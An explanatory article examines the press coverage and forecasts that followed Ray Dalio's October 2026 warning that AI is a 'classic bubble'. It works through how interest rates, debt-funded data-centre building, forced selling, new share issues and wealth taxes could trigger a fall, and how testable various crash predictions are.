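# Press speculation on when and why the AI bubble might burst after Ray Dalio's October 2026 warning

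## What did Ray Dalio say in October 2026?

On 7 October 2026 Ray Dalio, the American investor who founded Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds, told a business conference in Singapore that artificial intelligence was a "classic bubble" that would soon begin to burst. At the time, technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, a growing share of it borrowed, and US share prices had just reached record highs. Over the next few weeks, newswires, newspapers and investment websites repeated the warning and speculated about when the bubble would burst and what would trigger it.

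A bubble is a rise in asset prices well beyond what the assets' likely future earnings justify. It lasts as long as enough buyers expect prices to keep rising. A trigger is the event or pressure that starts the fall, and an asset can stay overpriced for years without one.

Dalio spoke in Singapore for himself, not for Bridgewater, though the phrase "Bridgewater founder" in a headline tends to obscure this. The Standard's *AI boom is in early bubble phase Bridgewater founder Ray Dalio says* (2026) dates the fund to 1975. Dalio sold his last shares and left the board in 2025, according to a June Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor as *Dalio sees AI bubble bursting as wealth is converted into money* (2026). He was then 76, and Bloomberg put his fortune at $21.5 billion.

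### The remarks

Dalio spoke on a panel at the Forbes Global CEO Conference, held at the Shangri-La hotel. The other panelists were Jenny Johnson, head of the asset manager Franklin Templeton; Dilhan Pillay, head of Singapore's state investor Temasek; and Chartsiri Sophonpanich, president of Bangkok Bank. Moira Forbes of Forbes Media moderated. Tan (2026) gives the fullest first-hand account in *AI bubble may burst soon amid financing concentration, rising rates*, an article for Singapore's Business Times. Reuters and Bloomberg also covered the session, and much of what people read in other countries seems to be based on Bloomberg's report.

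According to Tan, Dalio used the word "classic" for two reasons. The boom rests on a narrow group of companies, and investors are taking on more and more debt to stay in it. He also saw "a lot of pressure from all the supply" for interest rates to rise much further. He presumably meant the supply of debt, which is also the interpretation in 东方财富网's *达利欧：AI正接近泡沫破裂的临界点* (2026), a Chinese report of the speech. Borrowers who want to sell more bonds have to offer higher returns to find buyers. The higher rates do no visible harm at first, but Dalio called the moment they start to hurt "the point at which the bubble begins to burst". He said markets had not reached that point, but "I think we're close to that."

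The word "that" at the end of that sentence refers to the point at which higher rates begin to hurt. *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne in Singapore, supports this reading. In it, Dalio says that rising rates had not "yet had a negative effect on other things", and that the bubble would start to burst once they did. His claim was therefore conditional, though he judged that the condition was close to being met. He did not say how fast or how far prices would then fall.

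The other trigger Dalio named was a need for cash. Tan reports that he complained that people confuse money with wealth. Dalio defines money as a claim on goods and services, and wealth as the capacity to produce them or the output itself. *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026), a report from the Indian wire service IANS published by Prokerala, quotes him as saying that everybody says "I'm worth a billion dollars", "but OK, try to spend that". A billionaire whose fortune is in shares has to sell some before spending it, and if many owners sell at once, the price drops. Dalio gave wealth taxes as one thing that could force such sales. A wealth tax applies to what people own, not what they earn in a year, so someone with valuable shares but little cash may have to sell shares to pay it. *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he made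 the same distinction in August, when he said people were getting wealthy but "can't spend the wealth".

Dalio told the panel that how terrific a technology is and how terrific an investment it makes are different questions. Pringle (2026) reports in *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* that he had predicted a fortnight earlier that AI would be among the biggest forces ever for productivity and also a bubble with devastating effects on many people. The Business Times captioned his photograph with a remark in favour of diversification, which he called "the free lunch". Spreading one's money around is ordinary advice, and much milder than advice to sell.

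Dalio gave no date and named no company. Neither appears in Tan's report, the Reuters report, or the Bloomberg quotations that other outlets repeated, and a financial reporter who had heard him give either is unlikely to have left it out. His only indication of timing was "close", which could mean weeks or a couple of years. Anything more exact in the later coverage came from other people.

### What the headlines made of it

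The Business Times put "soon" in its headline, although in the opening sentence Tan wrote only that markets "may be close" to the bursting point. The Chinese finance site 金融界 went further with *AI泡沫即将破裂* (2026), whose title means "the AI bubble is about to burst". The full headline adds a question mark and then a line in which Dalio warns that "we" are already very near a dangerous tipping point. No English-language report of the panel attributes the word "dangerous" to him.

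The Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ reported that an American billionaire had predicted the end of the AI cycle. *Классический мыльный пузырь* (2026), its article, which credits Bloomberg for the quotations, also omits a step of Dalio's argument. It says rates are continuing to rise "and this" is the point where the bubble starts to burst. Dalio put that point later, when the rises begin to do damage. The difference matters for testing his prediction, because under the Russian version the bubble should already have started to burst by 7 October.

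Outlets also disagreed about the main trigger. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Ray Dalio warns the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026) calls interest rates "the pin". The Business Index's *Ray Dalio Says the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026) says the bubble will burst when paper billionaires try to cash out, and that bond yields only add to the selling. Both readings have some basis in what Dalio said, since he named both triggers and, as far as the reports show, did not rank them.

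### The market that day

A share index tracks the combined price of a fixed list of companies. The S&P 500 covers about 500 large US companies, and the Nasdaq 100 covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Prokerala and 金融界 reported that both indexes hit record highs in the week of the speech, helped by optimism about technology companies' earnings.

A record high in the index does not mean that most shares are doing well, because these indexes give more weight to companies with a higher market value. If a company that makes up 8% of an index rises by 10%, it lifts the index by 0.8%, while the same rise in a company that makes up 0.1% lifts it by only 0.01%. A few giants can therefore raise an index while many of its members fall. Dalio had this concentration in mind, and something like it was happening in October. Rao (2026) reported in *Investors warn of AI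 bubble as tech stocks reach record highs*, an item for the news company Semafor, that gains for AI companies had more than made up for declines among financial, healthcare and consumer businesses.

The closing prices above 24/7 Wall St.'s 7 October item show the S&P 500 down 0.37% at 7,807.60 and the Nasdaq 100 down 0.40% at 31,161.40. The prices are undated but probably from that day, which would mean that US shares fell slightly on the day of the warning, well within the normal range of daily moves.

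Bonds were in much worse shape. A bond's yield, in its simplest form, is its annual payment divided by its current price. A bond that pays $5 a year yields 5% at a price of $100 and 6.25% at $80. New borrowers have to offer lenders a comparable return, so falling bond prices make new borrowing more expensive. Reuters, in the report that AsiaOne carried, blamed higher energy prices and occasional sharp sell-offs in the bond market for borrowing costs at multi-decade highs in the major economies. More increases looked likely. On the afternoon of the speech, the betting exchange Kalshi showed an 80% chance that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would raise its rate before the end of the year, even as President Trump was saying that rates should come down.

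Whether any of this hurts a technology company depends on its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. Suppose a company makes $100 billion a year from its operations and spends $120 billion on data centres. Its free cash flow is minus $20 billion, so it has to borrow, sell new shares or use up savings. Borrowing $20 billion costs $1 billion a year in interest at 5% and $1.4 billion at 7%. A company that can pay for its data centres with cash from its operations is mostly unaffected by the bond market.

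Much AI spending was on the wrong side of that line. Tan's article links to a Morgan Stanley figure of more than $500 billion for AI debt issued worldwide in 2026. Each extra percentage point of interest on that much debt would cost $5 billion a year. On the same day, 24/7 Wall St. relayed a projection by the consultancy Bain that new data centres would need $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion by 2030. ПРАЙМ set Dalio's remarks beside research by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School, who argues that AI financing adds to systemic risk in the United States because companies are taking on debt and relying on unconfirmed revenue.

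An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. IPOs are relevant to Dalio's point about cash because they give founders, staff and early backers a market where they can eventually turn paper wealth into money. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing an IPO that October.

Some people in the market disagreed with Dalio the same day. Rohit Sipahimalani, Temasek's chief investment officer, told another Singapore conference, the Milken Institute Asia Summit, that the AI narrative was the biggest risk to the market but looked very strong for now. He worried about safety problems, regulation, and customers failing to see a return on their spending as 2027 goes on, but did not list interest rates. Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, rejected the word "bubble" for now. BNN Bloomberg's *Existential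 threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026) reports his argument that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were trading at low multiples (share price divided by a measure such as yearly earnings per share) compared with their own history. This is a serious objection, since a bubble by definition needs prices to run ahead of earnings. But it depends on the earnings holding up, and if they come from AI spending, as Nvidia's do, a cut in that spending would make the same price look expensive.

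### How the story spread

Tan's article went online at 1:16 p.m. Singapore time, and IANS published its version about an hour and a half later. IANS is a wire service that sells stories to other publishers. This one appeared on Prokerala, an Indian portal that relies on advertising and also offers horoscopes. The IANS story is still one of the more careful ones, because it says that higher rates "could eventually" burst the bubble.

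Rao's item for Semafor followed that evening in Singapore, at 6:32 a.m. New York time. Semafor sends free newsletters to business and political readers and makes its money from advertisers, sponsors and events. Semafor's *Confronting a Global Economic Reordering* (2026) advertises a typical event, an invitation-only dinner in Bangkok a week after Dalio's speech, with executives from Google, the Singapore bank DBS and the Indian technology company Infosys.

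At 3:05 p.m. New York time, Yahoo Finance, a free portal that sells advertising and premium subscriptions, posted a one-sentence summary of the warning on X. 24/7 Wall St., a free investment site that depends mainly on advertising, turned the post into an item. The item lists no other source, and the post had five likes when the site copied it. 24/7 Wall St. added a claim that the next inflation figure now mattered more to expensive AI shares than their own earnings. That claim could follow from Dalio's argument, since high inflation tends to push rates up. But no report of the panel has him comparing inflation figures with earnings, and a reader of the item could easily think he did.

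The Chinese reports and an article in Business Today, an Indian business magazine, came out on 8 October. The Sensex, an index of 30 companies on the Bombay exchange, and the Nifty, an index of 50 on the National exchange, both fell that week, and Indian outlets reported the falls alongside the warning.

The Motley Fool came last, with articles on 11 and 24 October. It is an American company that publishes free articles about shares, which also advertise its stock-picking subscriptions. *Billionaire Ray Dalio's Blunt 6-Word Statement on AI Sends a Chilling Message*, an earlier Motley Fool article reposted by the broker Webull, breaks off near the top to offer readers the "10 best stocks to buy right now" if they join the company's Stock Advisor service. Readers who are nervous about a particular share are good potential customers for such a service. In October, The Motley Fool added the company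 name that Dalio had left out, and asked whether SpaceX could burst the bubble.

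## How could interest rates or a need for cash burst a bubble?

Higher interest rates, one of the two triggers Dalio named, can lower the share price of even a company with no debt, because they reduce the present value of its future profits.

### What higher rates do to share prices

A share gives its owner a claim on part of a company's future cash. The value of that cash today depends on what the investor could earn elsewhere. If the alternative pays 8% a year, $100 due in one year is worth $92.59 now, because $92.59 invested at 8% grows to $100. $100 due in 20 years is worth $21.45. Economists call this calculation discounting. The 8% is the required return, roughly the yield on government bonds plus a premium for the extra risk of shares. If the required return rises to 9%, the payment due in one year loses about 1% of its value, and the one due in 20 years loses 17%.

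If the payments grow at a constant rate forever, their present values add up to a short formula:

price = next year's cash flow / (r − g)

Here r is the required return and g is the growth rate, which must be lower than r. If a company's cash flow grows by 5% a year and the required return is 8%, its shares are worth 1/(0.08 − 0.05), or 33.3 times next year's cash flow. At a required return of 9%, they are worth 25 times, a fall of 25%. For a company growing by 2% a year, the same change lowers the value from 16.7 to 14.3 times, a fall of only 14%.

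The fast grower loses more because more of its value lies far in the future. At a required return of 8%, cash due more than ten years from now makes up about 75% of its price, against 56% for the slow grower. Many AI companies depend even more on distant cash, since they have little or no free cash flow today. No real company grows at one rate forever, so the formula is only a rough guide to how sensitive a price is to the required return.

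In autumn 2026, shares did not behave as this arithmetic suggests. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen by nearly 0.6 percentage points since late July and reached 5.35% on the day of Dalio's speech, according to *Treasury yields breach 21-year high* (Once, 2026). If the required return had risen by the same amount, the fast grower in the example would have lost about 17% of its value. Yet the Nasdaq Composite index closed at a record on 5 October, the day the ten-year yield had its highest close since April 2002, according to *U.S. stocks close higher despite surging Treasury yields* (Xinhua, 2026).

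One explanation is that investors also raised their forecasts of growth. If r and g both rise by 0.6 points, the price stays the same. Dalio agreed with this explanation the day after his speech, saying that shares had absorbed the rise "because there's enough earnings growth and there's enough expected return" (Duprey, 2026, *Ray Dalio Warns Stocks Are Running Out of Room for Error*). The other explanation is that investors accepted a smaller premium over bonds.

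The Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026, summarised in 第一财经's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), put the premium that investors expect for the risk of holding shares near the bottom of its historical range. It also found that share prices had fallen relative to expected earnings over the past year, because expected earnings had grown. The small premium supports Dalio's case, since investors who already accept little extra return have less room to accept even less.

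Past rate rises give mixed evidence on whether higher rates burst bubbles. The Fed doubled its main rate from 3% to 6% between February 1994 and February 1995, and the boom in American shares went on for another five years. It raised rates again from June 1999, and technology shares peaked the following March. In 2022 the S&P 500 fell by roughly 25% between January and October as rates rose, and then ChatGPT came out and the market recovered. Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the asset manager GMO, told Lichtenberg that AI had "deferred" the end of an older bubble "while making it larger". His claim is hard to test because a bubble that has not yet burst looks much like a justified boom.

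Professional investors also disagreed about the 2026 rise. When the ten-year yield passed 5% in September, strategists at the bank Barclays warned that rates above that level "have typically become a more persistent headwind for equities". The research arm of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, told clients the same day that it still favoured risky assets. Xinhua's *U.S. 10-year treasury yield hits highest level since 2007 amid inflation fears* (2026) reports both notes. Yields were climbing again on 1 October, and the S&P 500 was heading for its seventh loss in eight days, according to Rock 102's *Rising bond yields rattle markets worldwide and overshadow hopes for AI stocks* (2026), an Associated Press story. Shares reacted to rates that autumn, but the losses were small and buyers soon returned.

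### Borrowing to build data centres

A company that borrows to build a data centre owes interest before the building earns anything. Suppose it borrows $10 billion for a centre that takes two years to build and then earns money for six years before its chips need replacing. At 5% interest, the debt grows to $11.0 billion by the time the centre opens, and paying it off over the six years takes $2.17 billion a year. At 7%, the debt grows to $11.4 billion and the payments rise to $2.40 billion a year. If the data centre brings in $2.3 billion a year after running costs, it makes a small profit at 5% and a loss at 7%.

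A company that expects the loss will probably not build. It then orders no chips, which lowers the chipmaker's earnings even if the chipmaker has no debt. The damage from higher rates could therefore spread from a few heavy borrowers to the whole AI trade, meaning the buying of shares that investors expect to gain from AI.

Higher yields mainly hurt companies that still have to borrow. Most large companies borrow at fixed rates, so a rise in yields costs them nothing on old bonds until they have to replace them. Some have locked in their rates for a very long time. Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold £1 billion of 100-year bonds and received £9.5 billion of orders from investors, according to TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* (2026).

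By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026, according to the Fed, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing had grown from under 6% to about 31% of the bonds sold by financially solid companies outside the finance industry. Public debt outstanding exceeded $1.1 trillion, excluding private loans, which are harder to count. Morgan Stanley had forecast nearly $570 billion of borrowing for the whole year, Zawya (2026) reported. The Fed and Morgan Stanley figures may cover different debts, but borrowing seems to have exceeded expectations.

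Debt is only part of what these companies owe. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, adds up seven companies' leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the largest US bank groups have nearly $1 trillion at stake in technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and others involved in AI finance.

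All of them were borrowing when interest rates were high. On 7 October the ten-year US yield reached 5.368% before settling near 5.29%, and the thirty-year yield ended near 5.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Treasury yields touch multi-year highs* (2026). Companies usually pay higher rates than the government. Dalio blamed the supply of debt for the pressure on rates, but most of that supply came from governments. The US Treasury alone offered $119 billion of notes and bonds in three auctions that week. The auction on the day of his speech went well, and yields eased afterward.

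The usual objection to the debt argument is that the biggest AI spenders are very profitable. Fortune (2026) reported in March that cash from operations was paying for much of the building. The Fed agreed that strong cash flows had reduced the need to borrow, "at least" until 2026. Duprey's figures for the latest quarter, in billions of dollars, show large differences between companies:

| Company | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
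|---|---:|---:|
| Nvidia | 2.7 | 21.3 |
| Microsoft | 35.8 | 19.6 |
| Meta | 30.1 | 0.8 |
| Oracle | 28.5 | −5.4 |
| CoreWeave | 6.4 | −5.7 |
| Alphabet | 44.9 | −5.9 |

Alphabet and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had about the same shortfall between cash from operations and capital spending. But Alphabet's operations brought in roughly $39 billion, or 87% of its capital spending, while CoreWeave's brought in about $0.7 billion, or 11%. If Alphabet borrowed its whole shortfall for a year, an extra percentage point of interest would cost it less than $0.25 billion, which it could easily absorb. Higher rates might force CoreWeave to stop building.

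Higher rates would therefore probably hurt smaller borrowers first, and these borrowers had taken on much of the AI debt. Earlier in 2026, Goldman Sachs counted nearly $500 billion of AI debt and attributed only 40% of it to the hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run the largest data-centre networks.

Profits can also look healthy while a company runs short of cash. Under normal accounting rules, a company spreads the cost of a data centre over the years it expects to use it. If it pays $12 billion this year for equipment that should last six years, its profit falls by only $2 billion a year, though it has already spent the cash. On 8 October, Dalio similarly warned that companies can report earnings without getting cash back from their investments.

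Optimists also point to record backlogs, the orders that customers have signed but not yet paid for. A backlog is a good reason to build if the customers can pay. Some of these customers are AI companies that rely on investors for cash, and some of those investors are their suppliers. When a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's revenue rises by $10 billion without any money from an outside customer. The Fed also noted that chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of chips that serve as security for loans. If demand for AI computing fell, a chipmaker could lose sales and have to pay out on its guarantees at the same time. The IMF also looked at such circular financing in April 2026 and judged its effect on financial stability to be modest so far.

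### Selling shares to get cash

A need for cash can bring prices down even if rates don't change. Dalio's usual example, which Lichtenberg reported in August, is a company that raises $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. If it has 100 million shares and sells 5 million to new investors at $10 each, the earlier owners have 95 million shares with a market value of $950 million, though nobody has paid anything like that for them.

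Now suppose some owners need money and will sell 10 million shares at any price, but buyers have only $40 million to spend. The shares sell for $4 each. The market then values every other share at $4 too, so the company's value drops from $1 billion to $400 million, a paper loss of $600 million from $40 million of trades.

Real markets are usually less severe than this, because a lower price attracts buyers and owners who do not need the money can wait. The danger comes from owners who cannot wait, most often because of debt. In another of Dalio's examples, an investor buys a stake for $100 and borrows against it, and the price falls to $25 while the loan stays the same. Suppose the loan is $50. US brokerage rules generally require the investor's equity (the shares' value minus the loan) to be at least 25% of the shares' value, so the broker asks for more money once the price drops below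 $66.67. An investor without spare cash has to sell, which lowers the price a little further and may force other borrowers to sell.

Dalio's account of the 1929 crash, in a November 2025 essay reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *Dalio interprets "When will the bubble burst* (2025), begins with investors buying shares on credit in the 1920s. Interest rates rose, partly because so many people were borrowing, and investors sold shares to repay their loans. Falling prices then reduced the value of the shares that backed other loans, so lenders cut back and more people had to sell.

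There was plenty of such borrowing in the 2020s. Margin debt, the money investors borrow against their shares, stood at a record $1.2 trillion in November 2025, according to Roytburg's *Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns the latest market boom is* (2025). A year later, the Fed found that hedge funds' borrowing was the highest since its data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds accounted for much of it. But household debt was low by historical standards relative to the economy, and banks had capital near record levels. A wave of forced selling would therefore more likely start with funds and traders than with families.

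Dalio also compares total wealth with total money. He puts US financial wealth at about 8.5 times the amount of money, close to the peaks before the crashes of 1929 and 2000, according to IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio Says US Facing Worse Than a Recession*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because owners never all sell at once, and when one sells, the buyer's cash passes to the seller, who can use it to buy something else. A high ratio means that a rush to sell would be very damaging, but it doesn't make one more likely.

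In the same essay Dalio argues that bubbles burst mainly because of a shortage of cash, and less because of doubts about future profits. This seems too strong, because such doubts can lower prices even when nobody is short of cash. In the formula above, cutting expected growth from 5% to 4% lowers the price by 25%, as much as raising the required return from 8% to 9%.

Some analysts think expected profits are the weak point in 2026. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs and Peter Berezin of BCA Research suggested to investors that AI might be an "earnings bubble", in which share prices look reasonable next to profits but the profits will not last. Share prices in July gave some sign that investors were asking whether the profits would last. In one week Microsoft rose 18% and Amazon 10%, while Meta fell nearly 10% and Alphabet 4%, although all four reported strong earnings. Lichtenberg took this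 to mean that investors no longer rewarded AI spending for its own sake. A sudden need for cash would not explain why they sold Meta and bought Microsoft.

### New shares

Dalio counts rising interest rates and a surge in new shares as the two main forces that burst a bubble. "There's almost nothing that's easier to produce than stock," he said on the podcast that Lichtenberg reported on. Investors may buy the new shares with cash they would otherwise have spent on existing ones.

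If investors put $30 billion of savings into shares each month, companies spend $20 billion buying back their own, and existing owners sell $50 billion, prices hold steady. But if the companies stop their buybacks and sell $30 billion of new shares instead, there are $80 billion of shares for sale and only $30 billion to buy them with. Prices then have to fall until some sellers change their minds or new buyers turn up.

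In 2026, Alphabet suspended its buybacks and instead raised $49.6 billion by selling shares, according to Duprey, who also reports a $20 billion share sale by Oracle. By June, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together raised $255 billion from shares and bonds, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

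IPOs can add shares to the market in two steps. A company often sells only a small part of itself at first, and a lock-up stops insiders from selling for a set period. If the company floats 5% of its shares, the number of tradable shares can grow up to twentyfold once all restrictions end. Insiders rarely sell everything, but traders know the date in advance and may sell before it.

In September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company would probably wait until 2027 to hold its IPO. Choe (2026) pointed out in *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* that this would postpone a large potential payout for SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, and other early backers. The delay keeps a large number of new shares off the market for now, but a backer that needs money sooner may have to borrow it or sell something else.

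A company that sells $50 million of new shares at a fair price has $50 million more in the bank, so its old shares need not lose value. Unlike bonds, shares require no interest payments, so a company that raises money this way is safer if rates rise. Heavy share sales may also be more a symptom of high prices than a cause of their fall, because executives like to sell when they think buyers are paying too much. Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management uses them as a warning sign, along with extreme prices, a rush of new investors and a widespread belief that overpriced shares will keep rising. Dalio said that a friend who runs an AI company expected a downturn and was raising hundreds of millions of dollars to buy struggling competitors.

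### Wealth taxes

The wealth taxes that Dalio mentioned in Singapore could force even people with no debts to sell shares. Someone with $1 billion in shares and $5 million in cash would owe $20 million under a 2% tax, and would have to find another $15 million.

Dalio applied the same reasoning to the whole country in his 2025 essay. American households own about $150 trillion, less than $5 trillion of it in cash, according to Business Today's *'Watch out for a burst'* (2025). The article puts the yearly bill for a 1% to 2% tax on that wealth at $1 trillion to $2 trillion, but the correct range is $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion, and the higher figure is more than half of all the cash. Shares would be an obvious thing to sell to pay the tax, particularly for the richest tenth of Americans, who own nearly 90% of them.

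But a tax on all household wealth is much bigger than the taxes politicians usually propose. Roytburg mentions a proposal that California was considering in late 2025, which was a one-time 5% tax on billionaires. The billionaire in the example above could also borrow the $15 million, or sell 1.5% of the shares over several months. The government would spend the money, and some of it would end up back in shares. Dalio would presumably owe a national wealth tax himself, so he is not a neutral judge of its dangers.

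Announcing a tax might do more harm than collecting it. Owners who expected others to sell would want to sell first, and some might move abroad. But a legislature would have to pass the tax before anyone owed it, so investors would have some warning. Bond yields, by contrast, were already rising when Dalio spoke.

### Dalio's bubble indicator

Dalio's judgement that AI is a bubble rests partly on an indicator he developed at Bridgewater. He explained it in 2021 in Bridgewater's *Stock Market Bubble?*, which lists six questions:

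- How high are prices by traditional measures?
- Do prices assume conditions that cannot last?
- How many new buyers have entered the market?
- How optimistic are investors?
- How much are buyers borrowing?
- How far ahead have buyers and businesses committed themselves, for example by building factories?

Bridgewater answers each question with several statistics, which it combines into a gauge for each share. It then combines the gauges into one reading for the whole market and compares that with readings going back to 1910. A reading at the 90th percentile would be higher than 90% of past readings.

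The second gauge depends directly on interest rates because it measures how fast earnings must grow for shares to outperform bonds. In a simplified version, a share that costs 33.3 times its yearly cash flow returns 3% a year before any growth. For the share to beat bonds that yield 4.7%, its cash flow has to grow by more than 1.7% a year, and if bonds yield 5.3%, by more than 2.3%. Rising bond yields can therefore make the market look more like a bubble even when share prices stay the same.

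Dalio published the questions and some of the results, but he called the exact construction proprietary, so outsiders do not know all the statistics or their weights. *The Popping of the Bubble Stocks* (Dalio, 2022) adds that he writes his indicators as decision rules that he can test on past data. This is only partly reassuring, because outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

It is also unclear whether Dalio still uses the 2021 version of his method. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg Television that US shares were close to the levels of 1929 and 2000. *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the indicators behind that claim as measures of sentiment, concentration and valuation, but concentration was not among the six questions he used in 2021. Dalio may have changed the method since, or the description may be imprecise.

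The sixth gauge has very probably risen since 2021, when it was the lowest of the gauges because companies had cut their investment during the pandemic. By 2026 they were building data centres at a pace that the Fed thought might soon overtake that of the 1990s telecoms boom.

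## Can anyone say when the bubble will burst?

Most forecasters who predicted in 2026 when the AI boom would end chose 2027 or early 2028. Their forecasts are more useful than Dalio's "close" because a specific date can be proved wrong. But some forecasters changed their minds within weeks, and a few commentators thought the bubble had already burst.

### Forecasts with a date

Within a day or so of Dalio's speech, Bloomberg reported that Joachim Klement, a London strategist at the investment bank Panmure Liberum, saw a risk of the worst S&P 500 crash since 2008. Mark (2026), in *New warning on AI stock crash*, reposted the opening of the article, in which Klement says the bubble will "either burst in 2027 or in 2028". His reasons were that the hyperscalers had used up most of their free cash flow and that debt was becoming too expensive for them.

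In *标普500明年底恐暴跌至5000点？*, a Chinese account of the same interview, 卞 (2026) adds that Klement expected the S&P 500 to end 2027 at 5,000, 36% below its early October level. That fall would be slightly larger than the 34% drop of early 2020 and much smaller than the 57% drop of 2007 to 2009.

This forecast's target will be wrong if the index is well above 5,000 on 31 December 2027, and its date will be wrong if the AI trade is still intact at the end of 2028. The target and the date also don't fit together very well, because a bubble that burst in 2028 would probably leave the index far above 5,000 at the end of 2027.

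In mid-September, Klement's target for the end of 2027 was still 8,300, about 6% above the October level. About three weeks later, he was forecasting the worst crash in 18 years. Bond yields rose in that time, but not by enough to explain such a big change on their own. In a column that Gulf Times published around June, he had not expected the AI boom to come to "a crashing stop any time soon".

Klement admitted that he might be early. He told clients not to sell until the S&P 500 fell below its 200-day moving average, which is the average of its last 200 closing prices, and then to move into food, tobacco and drug companies. The index fell below that average in November. Panmure Liberum then took "a fully defensive position" and told clients that the bubble was "about to burst", according to Young (2026), in *UK stocks are "best hiding place" as AI bubble nears burst*. If the bubble did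 burst in November, it burst before the period Klement had originally predicted.

The 200-day rule responds to a fall in prices and does not predict one. In a steadily rising market, the average is roughly the price 100 trading days earlier, or a little under five months. If the index has been rising by 1% a month, the average is about 5% below the current price, so investors who follow the rule sell after a fall of about 5%. They accept that loss because they no longer need to guess the date. The rule also gives false alarms. The S&P 500 fell below its average in March 2025 but was at a record high by the end of June. Anyone who sold in March and waited for the index to climb back above the average paid more to buy back in.

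Capital Economics, a London research firm, predicted in an early forecast that the S&P 500 would peak at 6,500 in 2025 and the bubble would burst in 2026, according to Arabian Business' *AI-driven stock bubble to burst in 2026, report finds*. By February 2026 the firm had moved its date for the burst to 2027, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027*. In June it called the bubble "close to bursting", but still expected the index to end 2026 at 8,250 before falling by 21%, according to Fortune (2026).

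On 7 October the S&P 500 was 20% above the level at which Capital Economics had first expected it to peak. But if the falls of autumn 2026 turn out to be the start of the crash, the firm will have replaced a correct date with a wrong one less than a year before the crash began.

Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard published one of the most detailed forecasts on 22 October. Wallstreetcn reports that he expects the boom to end in early 2028, with the S&P 500 down 30% and technology shares down 40%. He also predicts $125 billion to $190 billion of credit losses and the loss of about 800,000 jobs connected with building data centres. These details make the forecast easier to check later, but they don't make the date more likely to be right. Perkins listed six possible triggers and thought any one of them could burst the bubble.

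One of the six triggers has a rough timetable. Companies start taking yearly charges against profit for a data centre only when it opens, and Perkins thinks AI companies' accounts could look completely different within 12 months as more centres open. Another trigger is disappointing revenue. He cites research that AI companies would need $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion in revenue a year by 2030, about 14 times what they earn now, to justify their spending.

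Two days later, a forecast much like his was circulating without its date. 24/7 Wall St.'s *An investment firm warns the S&P 500 faces a 30% drop* (2026) relays a Kalshi post about an unnamed firm's warning of a 30% fall "if AI stocks 'go bust'". The firm was probably TS Lombard, since the figure and timing match. Without a name or a date, the warning is just a guess at how far the index would fall in an AI crash, and it can be proved wrong only if there is one.

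The strategist Dhaval Joshi forecast AI spending instead of share prices. In August he told Fortune (2026) that spending would most likely peak in late 2026 or the first half of 2027. Companies publish their capital spending every quarter, so anyone can check the forecast, although it takes several quarters to tell a peak from a pause. Joshi also said what would change his mind, which few forecasters do. He thinks AI profits depend on unsustainable margins, and he would reconsider if margins returned to normal without hurting profits.

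A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) wrote the same month that the bubble would "likely burst before the end of 2027". The word "likely" makes this forecast harder to test, because the bubble could outlast 2027 without proving it wrong.

### Forecasts with a probability

Giving a probability is better than calling a crash "likely", but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the probability was right. In *There's A 1-In-4 Chance Of A Stock Market Crash In 2026*, the trading site DayTrading.com put the chance at 25%. It defined a crash as a fall of at least 20% within three to nine months, and gave the usual odds as 10% to 15%.

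One year's outcome would be only weak evidence about whether the site's 25% forecast was right. A year without a crash would have a 75% chance if the site was right and an 87.5% chance if the true risk was an ordinary 12.5%, so a quiet year would be slight evidence for the ordinary odds. A crash would be twice as likely under the site's forecast as under the ordinary odds. Judging a forecaster who gives probabilities takes dozens of forecasts, enough to check whether events given a 25% chance happened about a quarter of the time. Almost nobody in the AI coverage has published that many.

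### Forecasts that nobody can test

The Motley Fool's article of 21 July, which Webull reposted, discusses Dalio's remark that "all great technology changes produce bubbles", made on 3 June in an interview at a Forbes conference in New York. The writer, Sean Williams, acknowledges that Dalio did not say when the AI bubble would burst. Williams supports the remark with the internet, nanotechnology and the metaverse, but three examples don't show that all great technologies produce bubbles. A fair test would start with a list of great technologies and count how many had none. Even if all of them had bubbles, that would not help an investor predict when the AI bubble will burst.

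In *Valuing AI* (2026), Jeremy Grantham defines a bubble as a price two standard deviations above its long-term trend after inflation. If prices followed a bell curve around their trend, they would be that high only about 2% of the time. GMO studied more than 300 such cases and found a few in which the world really had changed, such as oil after 1970. Grantham concludes that the American bubble will burst "sooner or later", which can never be proved wrong because it sets no deadline.

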